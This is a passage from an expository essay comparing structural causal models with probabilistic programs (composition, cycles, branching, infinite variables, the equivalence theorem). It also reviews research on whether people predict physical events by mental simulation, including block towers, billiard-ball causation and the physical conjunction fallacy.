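An SCM with one variable for each position could reproduce all of these numbers. Icard's next example is more troublesome. Bea and Cam are Alf's neighbors. Each would like to help if Alf were in trouble, unless the other is already helping. When they hear of the trouble, each checks whether the other is on the way and, if not, gets ready and goes without checking again.

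```
if A = 1 and C = 0 then D := 1      (Bea decides to help)
if A = 1 and B = 0 then E := 1      (Cam decides to help)
B := D                              (Bea goes)
C := E                              (Cam goes)
```

All the variables start at 0. If we hold A at 1, both neighbors decide to help and both go. If we hold A and B at 1, Cam sees that Bea is already going, E stays at 0, and Cam stays home. The program therefore supports the claims that if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go, and that if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go.

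No SCM with these variables can make both claims true, because SCMs satisfy the composition axiom. Here, the axiom implies that if setting A to 1 would make both B and C equal to 1, then setting both A and B to 1 would also make C equal to 1. To see why, suppose that with A set to 1, the equations have the solution B = 1 and C = 1. If we replace the equation for B with B = 1, that solution still satisfies every equation, because B was already 1. If there is only one solution, C must still be 1. The argument doesn't work for a program, because holding B at 1 from the start can interrupt the steps that lead to C, even if B would have reached 1 anyway.

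Ibeling and Icard (2023) point out in *Comparing Causal Frameworks* that the principle statisticians call consistency is a special case of composition. Under consistency, someone who took a drug and recovered would also have recovered if a doctor had made them take it. Without this principle, a doctor could learn nothing about prescribing the drug, even from perfect records of people who chose to take it.

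An obvious reply is that the example hides a change over time. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, concede that explicit time variables remove the conflict. Let B1 and C1 stand for being on the way when the other neighbor looks, and B2 and C2 for going afterward:

```
D  = A and not C1          E  = A and not B1
B2 = D                     C2 = E
```

B1 and C1 are 0 unless somebody intervenes. Setting A to 1 makes B2 and C2 equal to 1. Setting B2 to 1 as well changes nothing, so composition holds. Setting B1 to 1 keeps Cam at home. The two claims about Bea and Cam conflicted before only because B stood for both B1 and B2, which are now separate variables.

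The conflict also depends on how we define an intervention. In *Causal Graphs vs. Causal Programs*, Witty and Jensen (2018) intervene on a variable by replacing every line that assigns it a value. In Bea and Cam's program, this turns the third line into `B := 1`, which runs only after Cam has looked, so Cam goes. This sets only B2, whereas Icard's definition sets both B1 and B2.

Ibeling and Icard still think it too strict to require explicit times in every model, partly because a modeler may not know the order in which a system does things. In their example, a generative image model asked for a cityscape might produce clouds and a blue sky, but when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky, it might produce no clouds. Someone who can observe only the requests and the pictures needs a way to record this behavior, even though it violates composition. This is a good argument for a more permissive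 formalism when describing a system from outside, but it doesn't show that a more detailed description of the same system would also violate composition.

Ibeling and Icard's later work suggests that it need not. Their 2023 paper considers models that list the outcome of each intervention for each individual, as statisticians in the tradition of Donald Rubin do. Such a list can violate composition, but they prove that every such list is an abstraction of a more detailed one that an SCM can represent. Missing detail can therefore always explain a violation of composition.

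Variables can also be too coarse for reasons unrelated to composition. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) gives the example of a shell game in which one of two shells hides a dollar. Suzy turns over one shell, then the house turns over the other. Both shells end up turned over whichever one Suzy picks, but she wins the dollar only if she picks the right one. If the model has variables only for the two shells and the winnings, no SCM fits, because the equation for the winnings would have to give two different values for the same state of the shells. Adding a variable for Suzy's choice solves the problem. Peters and Halpern consider that variable redundant, since the intervention already specifies the choice, and prefer a model in which outcomes can depend directly on the intervention.

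### Causes that form a loop

If we read the four lines of Bea and Cam's program as equations, they reduce to B = not C and C = not B once A is 1. These equations have two solutions, and in each of them exactly one neighbor goes. When the program runs, both neighbors go, which is not a solution. The results differ because the causal graph has a loop from B to E to C to D and back to B, and loops work differently in programs and equations.

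Sometimes the equations fit the situation better. In an example from *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026), Anna and Kilian are having tea when the doorbell rings. Each will answer the door unless the other does. Rückschloß and Weitkämper treat everything as happening at once, so exactly one of them answers, each with probability one half. This is reasonable for two people at the same table. Icard's program is better for neighbors who look only once. The rule is the same in both cases, but the timing determines which causal claims are true.

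Loops can also allow events to cause each other without any outside cause. An earlier paper by Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), also called *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, describes two neighboring houses, each of which is on fire if a fire started there or if the other house is on fire. If no fire started anywhere, the equations still have a solution in which both houses are burning, each because of the other. A program that starts with no fires and applies the same rules never produces a fire. Rückschloß and Weitkämper therefore accept only solutions in which every event traces back to a cause outside the loop. Using separate variables for each moment would also rule out this solution, provided that neither house is burning at the start.

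The way a program assigns probabilities can also let effects influence their causes. In the 2026 paper, Anna hears the doorbell with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4. If both hear it, each is equally likely to answer, so Anna answers with probability 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. Suppose two children, Martina and Lukas, are at the door, and one of them eats a bar of chocolate if Anna answers. One standard semantics for probabilistic logic programs gives equal weight to every consistent outcome. When both adults hear the bell, there are three outcomes: Kilian answers, Anna answers and Martina eats the chocolate, or Anna answers and Lukas eats it. This raises Anna's overall probability of answering to 1/2. If Martina decides not to eat any chocolate, it falls back to 5/12, so her decision changes the probability that Anna answers the door. Rückschloß and Weitkämper fix this by determining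 who answers the door before determining who eats the chocolate.

### Programs that reverse cause and effect

In the examples so far, each variable has the same direct causes in every run. In a program with an if-statement, a variable's direct causes can differ from run to run. Here is a small version of a program that Witty and Jensen studied, with made-up numbers. The second number in each bell curve is its standard deviation.

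```
if flip(0.5):
    A ~ Normal(0, 1)
    C ~ Normal(0.8 × A, 0.6)
else:
    C ~ Normal(0, 1)
    A ~ Normal(0.8 × C, 0.6)
```

A causes C in half of the program's runs, and C causes A in the other half. In both branches, A and C have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. No one can tell from data on undisturbed runs, however much there is, that there are two branches.

Under the intervention do(A = 5), the values of C center on 0.8 × 5 = 4 when A causes C. When C causes A, the intervention has no effect on C, whose values center on 0. The distribution of C therefore has two peaks, one at 0 and one at 4. A graph fitted to the observational data could have the arrow in either direction. It would predict a single peak at 4 if the arrow ran from A to C, and a single peak at 0 if the arrow were reversed. A randomized experiment would give an average of 2, but only about 3% of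 runs produce a value between 1.5 and 2.5.

Witty and Jensen's program has two more variables: B, which depends on A, and D, which depends on B and C. They drew the program's parameters at random, generated data, and used a standard algorithm (max-min hill climbing) to learn a graph from the data. They compared the effects of do(A = 5) in the program and in the learned graph, and did the same with a program that had no branches. The graph learned from the unbranched program predicted the intervention's effects fairly well. The graph learned from the branching program matched the undisturbed data, but it missed the separate peaks after the intervention and gave high probability to values of C that the program rarely produces. A variant in which the two branches imply different patterns of independence gave similar results.

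The comparison was made by looking at plots, without measuring error or counting how often the algorithm failed. It is still convincing as a demonstration, because the two-variable case shows why the failure has to happen. Witty and Jensen suggest detecting hidden branches by looking for extra peaks after interventions.

Does this show that an SCM cannot represent the branching program? Witty and Jensen note that a graph would need A to be an ancestor of C and C to be an ancestor of A. But an SCM can include the coin flip as a switch, S, among its noise variables:

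```
A = U_A                    if S = 1,  otherwise 0.8 × C + 0.6 × U_A
C = 0.8 × A + 0.6 × U_C    if S = 1,  otherwise U_C
```

U_A and U_C are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These equations reproduce both peaks. They also count as acyclic under the definition that Peters and Halpern use, from Halpern's earlier work. It requires that, for each setting of the noise, the variables can be ordered so that no variable's equation depends on a later variable. The order may change with the noise. Here, A comes before C when S is 1, and C comes before A when S is 0.

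This reply works if the switch is noise. Suppose instead that A and C are the water levels in two tanks, and S is a valve that determines which tank feeds the other. People can turn the valve, so S should be one of the variables that the model explains. The definition doesn't let the order depend on such variables. A depends on C in one valve position and C depends on A in another, so the model counts as cyclic, although it still has exactly one solution under every intervention.

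With the switch, though, the model no longer has one acyclic graph for all runs, so methods that read independence or causal effects off such a graph don't apply directly. Someone also has to think of the switch, because the undisturbed data in the two-variable case contain no sign of it. Witty and Jensen's result is therefore evidence against learning one fixed graph from observations, but not against using SCMs to describe what a branching program does.

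### The equivalence theorem

In 2018, *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) proposed looking for classes of programs that obey composition. Ibeling and Icard found one the following year, in the same paper that discusses the radar example. Their theorem covers programs that meet four conditions:

1. The program writes each variable at most once and never changes it afterward.
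2. Each variable has a time, which is a whole number that a computer can calculate, and a variable can influence only variables with later times.
3. Holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing.
4. Under every computable intervention, the program eventually writes a value for every variable.

An intervention is computable if an algorithm can determine which variables it holds fixed and at what values. It may fix infinitely many variables.

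The SCMs in the theorem also have infinitely many variables, each with a time. Each equation may depend on any number of earlier variables but on no later ones, and a single algorithm must be able to calculate all the equations. Every program that meets the four conditions has a matching SCM of this kind, which gives every variable the same value under every computable intervention, and every such SCM has a matching program that meets the conditions. The theorem treats random choices as already made. Drawing those choices at random then adds probability to either kind of model.

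Bea and Cam's program violates the first three conditions. B is 0 when Cam looks and 1 later. B and C influence each other, so neither can be assigned an earlier time than the other. Holding B at 1, the value it would have reached anyway, changes C. The version with B1 and B2 meets all four conditions.

The tortoise-and-hare program needs only small changes. It assigns some of the hare's positions twice, which is easy to rewrite. It also stops when the hare catches up, so it never writes the later positions. It could instead keep running and mark those positions as "race over". This also solves a problem Icard raises, that the race might never end. The hare moves 1/4 × 4 = 1 unit per step on average, as fast as the tortoise, and eventually catches up with probability one, but it might never do so if the tortoise were even slightly faster. The theorem allows an endless race as long as the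 program eventually writes each position.

One direction of the proof turns an SCM into a program. The program goes through the variables one after another and calculates each one from its equation. If an equation depends on an earlier variable that has no value yet, the program calculates that variable first, which may require a still earlier one. Each variable's time is a whole number from zero up, so this chain must end. The program stores each value and never calculates it again, much as `mem` does in Church. The list of variables is infinite, so the program never finishes, but it eventually reaches every variable.

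The other direction turns a program into an SCM. The equation for a variable X gives the value the program writes for X when all the other variables are held fixed at chosen values. The fourth condition guarantees that the program writes a value. Since it does so after finitely many steps, only finitely many of the other variables can have affected the result. Ibeling and Icard change these one at a time to show that later variables make no difference. By the third condition, holding the other variables at the values they would have had anyway doesn't change X, so the program's own output satisfies all the equations. Since each equation depends only on earlier variables, the equations have just one solution, which must be the program's output.

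Applying this recipe to Bea and Cam's original program gives the equations with the loop. Exactly one neighbor goes in each solution to those equations, but both go when the program runs. The recipe fails here because the program doesn't meet the conditions.

Programs that meet the conditions obey composition and all the principles about counterfactuals that a well-known algorithm by Shpitser and Pearl needs to calculate causal effects. Ibeling and Icard take this as some support for treating such programs as causal models even if nobody has drawn a graph for them. Checking whether a set of causal claims is consistent is NP-complete with either finitely or infinitely many variables, so having infinitely many makes the problem no harder in principle.

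The theorem matches each variable in the program to one in the SCM. If a program meets the conditions and has only finitely many variables, the same construction gives an ordinary finite SCM. Adding variables for times, choices or switches can resolve the conflicts in this section, but no finite number is enough for the radar program. The important difference between models is therefore whether their list of variables is finite or unbounded, not whether they are written as equations or code.

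An SCM with infinitely many variables also resembles a program, because somebody has to write a single algorithm that calculates all its equations. The theorem does not cover practical differences, however, so two models can make the same causal claims even if one is far shorter, easier to learn or faster to run.

### What goes wrong with infinitely many variables

Times must be whole numbers because infinite models can fail otherwise. Peters and Halpern give an example with variables X1, X2, X3 and so on, each 0 or 1, and the equations X1 = X2, X2 = X3, and so on forever. A finite SCM without loops always has exactly one solution, but this infinite chain has no loops and has two solutions, all zeros and all ones. Each variable gets its value from the next, and no variable is the first cause. Whole-number times rule out the chain, because X1 would have to come after X2, X2 after X3, and so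 on, and whole numbers can't go down forever.

Ibeling and Icard use almost the same chain to show how infinite models differ from finite ones. Any finite set of claims from the chain is true in some model with proper times, but no such model makes all of the claims true.

Continuous time causes the same difficulty. A pendulum's state at any moment depends on its state at earlier moments, and there is always another moment between any two. Peters and Halpern drop equations for single variables, and their generalized structural-equations models instead directly specify the possible outcomes of each intervention. For a physical system, the outcomes are the histories that satisfy the system's differential equations whenever nobody is intervening.

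One of their examples is a circuit with a voltage source, a capacitor and an inductor. With their numbers, the charge on the capacitor at time t is 4 − 4 cos(t/2), and the capacitor breaks if the charge exceeds 6, which happens just after time 4. If the operators discharge the capacitor at time 4, the charge drops to zero, but the current keeps flowing and the charge later climbs past 9. If they instead interrupt the current between times 3 and 4, the charge stays close to 4 from then on. The model gives both results without dividing time into steps.

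The generalized models have no directed acyclic graphs, so the do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions from a graph, no longer applies. In *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, Halpern and Peters (2021) worked out which axioms hold for all such models with finitely many variables and values. These axioms include the rule that an intervention succeeds in setting its variable, but they don't include composition, so a generalized model can violate it.

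A modeler can avoid all this by dividing time into short steps and calculating each state from the one before. The times are then whole numbers, and the equivalence theorem can apply. Peters and Halpern object that somebody has to choose the step length and justify the approximation for each new system, although computer simulations of physics do work this way.

### Finding a program's direct causes

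Even when a program has a well-defined causal graph, there may be no way to find it. Icard calls X a direct cause of Y if there are two interventions that hold every variable except Y fixed, differ only in the value of X, and lead to different values of Y. We can test whether X is a direct cause of Y by trying pairs of interventions one after another. The search will eventually find such a pair if there is one, but otherwise it may go on forever. Computer scientists call such a question semi-decidable.

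Icard proves that no method can find the direct causes in every program. Any program that turns one number into another can be made into a new program that reads X, runs the original program on it and writes the result to Y. In the new program, X is a direct cause of Y unless the original gives the same result for every input. A general method for finding direct causes could therefore be used to decide whether any given program computes a constant function, which no algorithm can do. For example, suppose a program writes 1 to Y if X is an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and 0 otherwise. Then X is a direct cause of Y if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

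A finite SCM doesn't have this problem if its variables have finitely many values. With twenty yes-or-no variables, there are 2^18 = 262,144 ways to set the eighteen variables other than X and Y, and a computer can try them all. Programs can have this problem because they can have an unlimited number of variables, and a variable can have an unlimited number of possible values. Ibeling and Icard note that even the looser question of whether one variable ever influences another may be undecidable in their infinite models.

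No tool can take an arbitrary program and always return its causal graph. A tool could confirm the arrows that exist, but it could not always confirm that an arrow is missing. This is a worst-case result, and some programs are easy to analyze. For example, a reader can see from the four lines of Bea and Cam's program which variables affect which.

### Interventions that edit the code

Pearl's do() replaces an equation with a constant. Real experiments are often less tidy. Witty, Lew and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, consider whether a student's belief in their own ability affects success in a research project. Skill affects both belief and success, so observations alone can't settle the question. If belief does matter, the model might be:

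```
s ~ normal(mu_s, sigma_s)                        (skill)
b ~ normal(s, sigma_b)                           (belief)
o ~ bernoulli(logistic(0.73 × s + 0.72 × b))     (success)
```

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. If belief doesn't matter, the last line leaves out b. Witty and colleagues represent each experiment as a small program that edits this code:

| Experiment | Edit |
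|---|---|
| A pill that fixes the student's confidence | Replace the line for b with `b = 5` |
| Encouragement from an advisor | Add 3 to the mean of b |
| A test of the student's skills | Add 2 to the mean of s and divide the spread of b by 100 |

Only the imaginary pill is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Encouragement raises the student's belief without cutting its connection to skill. The test may teach the student something, and it also gives them a more accurate idea of their ability.

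To find out which model is right, Witty and colleagues start with equal probabilities for the two, apply the edits to both and compare the results with data. They demonstrated the method on simulated students for whom belief did matter, ten without any intervention and ten in each experiment. With only the students without an intervention, the probability that belief matters was low, perhaps because skill alone could explain the data and the simpler model had an advantage. The probability rose as they added the experiments. The demonstration used a single simulated data set, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliable it is.

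Most of these edits don't require a program. An SCM also allows replacing the equation for b with another equation, not just a constant. Programs make it convenient to combine edits and apply them automatically to many candidate models.

Counterfactuals need more care, because the edited program has to reuse the random choices from the actual run. Witty and colleagues leave open whether their arbitrary edits can support counterfactuals. According to *MultiVerse* (2019), programmers can write out abduction, action and prediction by hand in existing languages such as Pyro, but this is clumsy and creates several versions of the same model. Tavares and colleagues designed the language OmegaC, which has its own syntax and semantics for counterfactuals. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021) describes this line of work as adding a version of Pearl's do() to the language Omega, so that one query can combine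 what happened with what might have happened. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes a method for the logic-programming language ProbLog that uses two copies of the program, as in the example of the car that fails to start.

Witty and colleagues also allow edits that add variables to the program. An intervention on an SCM can replace any of its equations but cannot add variables, because the list of variables is part of the SCM's definition.

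## Do people predict physical events by running a mental simulation?

People can tell at a glance that a stack of dishes they have never seen before may topple, roughly which way it would fall, and that a cast-iron skillet on top would make it less stable. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people use an intuitive physics engine, a mental simulator that runs approximate, noisy physics forward to predict what objects will do. The name comes from the software that moves objects in video games. Such an engine is a probabilistic program, because each run makes random choices and produces one possible future. If people have one, that is a good reason to describe at least their intuitive theory of physics as a program.

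### Noise, physics and several runs

The proposed engine gets from a glance to a judgment in four steps:

1. It draws a scene at random from those that fit what the person sees. Perception is imprecise, so each object ends up slightly away from its true position. The engine may also add a small random force, such as a breeze or a bump.
2. It moves all the objects forward by a short time step, again and again, until they come to rest or time runs out.
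3. It repeats the first two steps several times with new random choices.
4. It summarizes the outcomes in a way that answers the question. For "Will it fall?", the summary is the proportion of blocks that fell, averaged over the runs.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus illustrate the second step with a falling ball. Davis and Marcus (2016), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, use two update rules, where Δ is the length of a time step and g is the acceleration of gravity:

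```
height(t + Δ)   = height(t) + Δ × velocity(t)
velocity(t + Δ) = velocity(t) - Δ × g
```

The computer applies both rules repeatedly until the height reaches zero. With several objects, it also has to check at every step which ones touch and calculate how hard they push on each other.

A made-up example shows the effect of the noise. A block sits at the edge of a table, with its center 0.1 block widths inside the edge, so it stays put. If perceived positions have a standard deviation of 0.2 widths around the true one, the simulated block's center is past the edge in 31% of runs, and the block falls. A second example is a tower with three joints, at each of which the weight above is centered 0.05 widths inside the edge of its support. The real tower stands, but each joint holds in only 60% of runs. If the errors are independent, all three hold in 21% of runs, so the engine gives a 79% probability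 of collapse. Battaglia and colleagues use this effect to explain the appeal of stone balancing, where the stones are balanced but nearly every similar arrangement would fall.

### Towers of ten blocks

In their first experiment, Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people pictures of 60 randomly stacked towers of ten blocks. The participants saw each tower six times and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether it would fall. The model used the Open Dynamics Engine, a free software package, to simulate physics. The model's predictions fit people's average ratings best (a correlation of 0.92) when the uncertainty about each block's position was 20% of the length of the block's shorter side and the random forces were about as strong as a light tap.

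Without noise, the same physics predicts exactly what each tower will do, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.64 with people's ratings. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but people rated it among the least stable of the 60, as the noisy model predicted. Participants saw the correct outcome after each answer but did not improve with practice, and another ten people who never saw the outcomes gave nearly the same average ratings. So people don't seem to have learned these judgments during the experiment.

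The later experiments asked new questions of the same model. In one, people predicted the direction in which a tower would fall, and their average answers were within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. In others, some blocks were ten times as heavy as the rest, with color showing which were which. In the last, people saw red and yellow blocks on a table, imagined someone bumping it, and judged which color would mostly fall off. Some of the tables had low barriers along their edges. Battaglia and colleagues compared the model each time with a version that ignored something relevant:

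| Judgment | Correlation with full model | What the other version ignored | Correlation with other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | Uncertainty | 0.64 |
| In which direction? | 0.80 | Uncertainty | 0.61 |
| Will it fall? (heavy and light blocks) | 0.80 | Differences in weight | 0.63 |
| In which direction? (heavy and light blocks) | 0.78 | Differences in weight | 0.41 |
| Red or yellow? (bump from any side) | 0.89 | Barriers | 0.68 |
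| Red or yellow? (bump from a known side) | 0.86 | Barriers | 0.64 |

The fits in the later experiments are more impressive than the 0.92 in the first, because Battaglia and colleagues kept the position noise they had already chosen. They adjusted only what each new task required, such as how much heavier the heavy blocks were and how strong the bump was.

They also estimated how many simulations people run. The fewer simulations a person averages, the more their answers should vary when they see the same tower again. For the block at the edge of the table, the standard deviation of the estimated chance of falling would be 0.27 with three simulations, 0.17 with seven and 0.05 with a hundred. People's answers varied about as much as they would with three to seven simulations. This estimate assumes that all the variation comes from the simulations. If some of it came from lapses of attention,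 people would be running more simulations than the estimate suggests.

People could also judge towers by applying rules learned from experience, without simulating anything. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* (2024) describes this long-standing theory. Someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall from a table expects a half-supported plate to fall too. Battaglia and colleagues tested models of this type, which combined features such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. The models did worse than the physics engine in every experiment, even when all the towers had the same height.

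That is good evidence against the particular features they tried, but weaker evidence that people simulate a fall step by step. In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, a companion paper about psychology, Davis and Marcus (2015) point out that a formula and a simulation of the same physics give the same answers, so answers alone cannot show which one a person used. Earlier researchers had also measured response times and eye movements, which can help distinguish the two methods.

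### Billiard balls, bricks and teleports

A physics engine can also answer questions about what would have happened. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B then rolls through a gate. Did A cause B to go through? Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, propose that people answer by removing A from the scene and simulating where B would have gone:

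```
P(A made the difference) = P(outcome changes | what happened, remove(A))
```

The operator `remove` is a version of Pearl's do(), but it deletes a whole object from the program's scene. The simulation keeps B's actual path up to the collision. From then on, it slightly changes B's direction at random in every time step, because nobody saw what B would have done without A.

In a preliminary study, 41 people watched 18 clips of collisions between two objects, A and B, and judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A. Another 41 people judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it. The two groups' average judgments had a correlation of 0.96. But the clips also differed in what actually happened, so people might have judged causation from the collision alone.

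The next experiment ruled this out with pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically. In both clips of one pair, A knocks B away from the gate. A brick would have blocked B anyway in one clip, but it is out of the way in the other. Another pair used a teleport that would have carried B to the gate if it was on. Switching it off changes what would have happened without moving anything on the screen. Gerstenberg's slides give average ratings from an earlier version of the experiment. People's agreement that A prevented B from going through was 9 out of 100 for one clip and 89.7 for the other clip in its pair. For a pair in which B did go through, agreement that A caused this was 86.7 for one clip and 18.6 for the other.

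All 82 participants in the 2021 version judged both causation and what would have happened without A. The two judgments correlated at 0.99 among those who answered the counterfactual questions first and 0.92 among those who answered them second. Those who answered them second gave A somewhat more credit when B would have gone in anyway. They may have cared more about how B got there, or been less sure where B would have gone, since they had not yet seen the clips replayed without A.

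These results are strong evidence that judgments about causes depend on counterfactuals. They are weaker evidence for simulation, because removing A leaves one ball rolling in a straight line without friction, and a person could just picture the line and check whether it meets the brick. A harder experiment had two possible causes and a target ball, so removing one ball often left two others that would still collide. The model's correlation with people's counterfactual judgments was 0.86, compared with 0.96 in the easier experiment, and the best-fitting noise was more than twice as large. People seem able to imagine such collisions, but less precisely.

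The three-ball clips also showed that making a difference to whether something happens is only part of causation. Suppose B hits A, which is standing still, and A then knocks the target through the gate. Without A, B might well have hit the target itself, so the model gives A only a 0.34 probability of having made the difference. But A clearly did something, so Gerstenberg and colleagues added a test of whether moving a ball very slightly would have changed when or where the target arrived. A passes this test. Another test is whether a ball would have been enough on its own. The resulting model predicted people's judgments better than one based on features of what actually happened.

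Eye movements provide more direct evidence of mental simulation. In a study described in Gerstenberg's slides, people asked whether A prevented B from scoring often looked along the path B would have taken, while people asked only whether B missed hardly ever did.

### Writing the engine as a causal graph

An SCM can represent everything the engine does to a tower. A rigid block has three coordinates for its position and three for its orientation, which is how Davis and Marcus arrive at 60 degrees of freedom for ten blocks. Each coordinate also has a velocity, so a block needs 12 variables and a tower needs 120. Over 100 time steps, that makes 12,000 variables. There are 45 pairs of blocks, and any of them might touch at any step. The equation for the velocity of block 3 at step 41 looks roughly like this:

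```
velocity_3[41] = velocity_3[40]
    + Δ × (weight_3 + push from the table
           + push from block 1 + push from block 2
           + push from block 4 + ... + push from block 10) / mass_3
```

Each push depends on where both blocks are and how they are moving, and it is zero unless they touch. In most steps nearly all of the pushes are zero, but the graph still needs arrows for them because any two blocks could collide in some arrangement. Each of the 60 velocities can depend on all 120 variables of the step before, so the graph needs up to 7,200 arrows per step for the velocities.

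A hundred steps is also a small number for a physical simulation. Davis and Marcus consider a compact disc dropped onto another from a height of one meter. It lands at about 4.5 meters per second, and if the time step is longer than a third of a millisecond, the simulation can miss the collision and let the discs pass through each other. At that resolution, simulating one second of a ten-block tower takes 3,000 steps and 360,000 variables, so people presumably use something much coarser.

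This SCM is finite, has no loops and makes the same predictions as the program. Adding an eleventh block would require 1,200 more variables and, at each of the 100 steps, ten more pairs of blocks, while the program, like the one for tug-of-war, would need no new rules.

None of the 12,000 variables represents whether the tower falls. A modeler can add one, such as F, which is 1 if any block ends up at least half a block lower than it started. But F has causes and no effects, so the intervention do(F = 1) would change F without moving any blocks. It therefore couldn't be used to predict whether a falling tower would wake the baby. To make the tower fall, the modeler would have to choose new positions for the blocks, and there are countless ways to do that. The program has the same problem, because "falls" is a summary that someone computes from the execution trace after the run, and the physics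 never uses it.

The alternative is to drop the blocks and keep only a few summary variables:

```
Falls = 1 if lean + bump + noise > 1, otherwise 0
Wakes = 1 if Falls = 1 and the baby is a light sleeper, otherwise 0
```

Now do(Falls = 1) has the right effect on the baby. The model is easy to compute, and someone who has only heard that the tower is leaning badly can use it. Davis and Marcus give the example of a child who is about to knock over a tower and doesn't need to know where each block will land, as long as the tower falls "with a satisfying clatter".

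But the summary model leaves out much of what people know about towers. Battaglia and colleagues built pairs of towers with blocks in identical positions that differed only in which blocks were heavy. The summary model must give the same answer for both towers in a pair. People's answers changed, and the changes had a correlation of 0.73 with those of the physics engine. The summary model also can't predict the direction of the fall or the color of the blocks that land on the floor. A modeler could add variables for these, but would have to add more for the next question. Interventions on the causes are also ambiguous. Setting the lean to zero could mean moving the top block or rebuilding the tower from the bottom, and one of these might leave a much sturdier tower than the other.

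### When a simple rule works better

If someone shakes a closed box of objects hard, a simulation has to follow every collision to predict whether the objects stay inside. This takes longer when there are more objects or their shapes are more irregular. People simply know that things in a closed container stay there. Davis and Marcus conjecture that such rules are an important part of human physical reasoning. This rule is itself a small causal model of the summary kind, with one variable for whether the box is closed and another for whether the objects stay inside.

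Rules also work when a person knows too little to start a simulation. To predict by simulation that an eel will stay in a closed fish tank, a person would have to know how eels swim, or else make up many possible ways of swimming and try them all. But people can make this prediction without knowing anything about eels. Similarly, a person can realize that a dining table won't fit on a bicycle before choosing a table.

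Some experimental evidence suggests that people switch to rules when they can. In a study that Davis and Marcus describe, participants watched a ball bounce around a table with obstacles and predicted whether it would reach a red or a green target first. A noisy simulation matched their answers in most cases. The exceptions were layouts in which every possible path would reach the same target first, where people found the answer much earlier than the simulation predicted.

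People get some simple physics badly wrong, which is another problem for the physics engine. When researchers asked participants to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string in mid-swing, many of the drawings had the wrong general shape. Participants did far better when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight. The physics is the same in both tasks, so people would do equally well on both if they always used a physics engine. People also make systematic mistakes about balance beams, although a balance beam is a kind of tower, and the procedure that Battaglia and colleagues used to generate towers would occasionally build one. Davis and Marcus say that the perceptual noise in the tower model cannot account for these mistakes.

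A defender can reply that catching and watching engage the physics engine, while drawings and verbal questions don't. This is plausible, since many of the best-known errors come from still pictures or descriptions. But it makes the theory harder to test unless somebody specifies beforehand which tasks engage the engine. In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (2021), Davis, Marcus and colleagues add that researchers have mostly studied the phenomena that physics engines handle well. Cutting food with a knife is as ordinary as stacking blocks but much harder to simulate. But *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (2019) extends the approach to liquids and cites preliminary evidence for sand.

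Brain research has not settled the matter. The study of liquids also cites functional MRI evidence for processing specific to physics. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) presents evidence that people have such a resource, but notes that it could work by simulation or by rules general enough to cover many situations. A brain area that is active during physical reasoning could likewise be running simulations or applying rules.

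### More likely together than alone

If people estimate probabilities by counting simulation runs, they should never judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. This prediction holds whatever the details of the simulated physics. People often make the opposite judgment, called the conjunction fallacy, about other people's characters or careers.

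In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) tested whether people judge two physical events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They showed 60 people short clips of a pink sphere dropping toward a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew toward the sphere. Each clip stopped before the cannonball could reach the sphere. Participants saw eight of the scenes twice, separated by other scenes. One time they judged how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass, and the other time they judged how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and that the sphere would then end up on the grass. Ratings averaged 37.4% for the grass alone and 44.7% for the hit and the grass together, and 72% of participants gave the combination a higher average rating.

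Running too few simulations would not explain this result, because averages over many people and scenes would still be in the right order, and the averages in the experiment were not. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 for the grass and 0.4 for the combination, and a person runs five simulations for each question. The combination will get the higher count about 26% of the time, but the grass will get the higher count about 50% of the time.

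Participants may have misread the question as "If the cannonball hits the sphere, how likely is the sphere to end up on the grass?", which can correctly have a higher answer. An experiment with 180 people used three different wordings and ruled out several such explanations. Another, with 100 people, found the error in different scenes. However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* (2020) reports that only some new physical tasks produced the error.

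### Leaving out the cannonball

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, reply that the argument applies only to full simulation, in which every object moves. People might save effort by simulating only the objects that seem relevant. On this account, they include the cannonball when asked about it hitting the sphere, but sometimes leave it out when asked about the sphere landing on the grass, because that question doesn't mention the cannonball.

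Let H stand for a hit, G for the sphere ending up on the grass, and s for the probability that a person includes the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. The model then has two equations:

```
P(H and G) = P(H) × P(G | H)

P(G) = s × [P(H) × P(G | H) + (1 - P(H)) × P(G | no H)]
       + (1 - s) × P(G | no H)
```

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the sphere is right above the hole, a hit has probability 0.8, and the sphere lands on the grass with probability 0.7 after a hit and 0.1 otherwise. The combination of a hit and a landing on the grass then has probability 0.56. A full simulation gives the grass alone a slightly higher probability, 0.58, as it should. A person who leaves out the cannonball imagines the sphere dropping into the hole and answers 0.1. If people include the cannonball half the time, their average answer for the grass alone is 0.34, far below the 0.56 for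 the combination.

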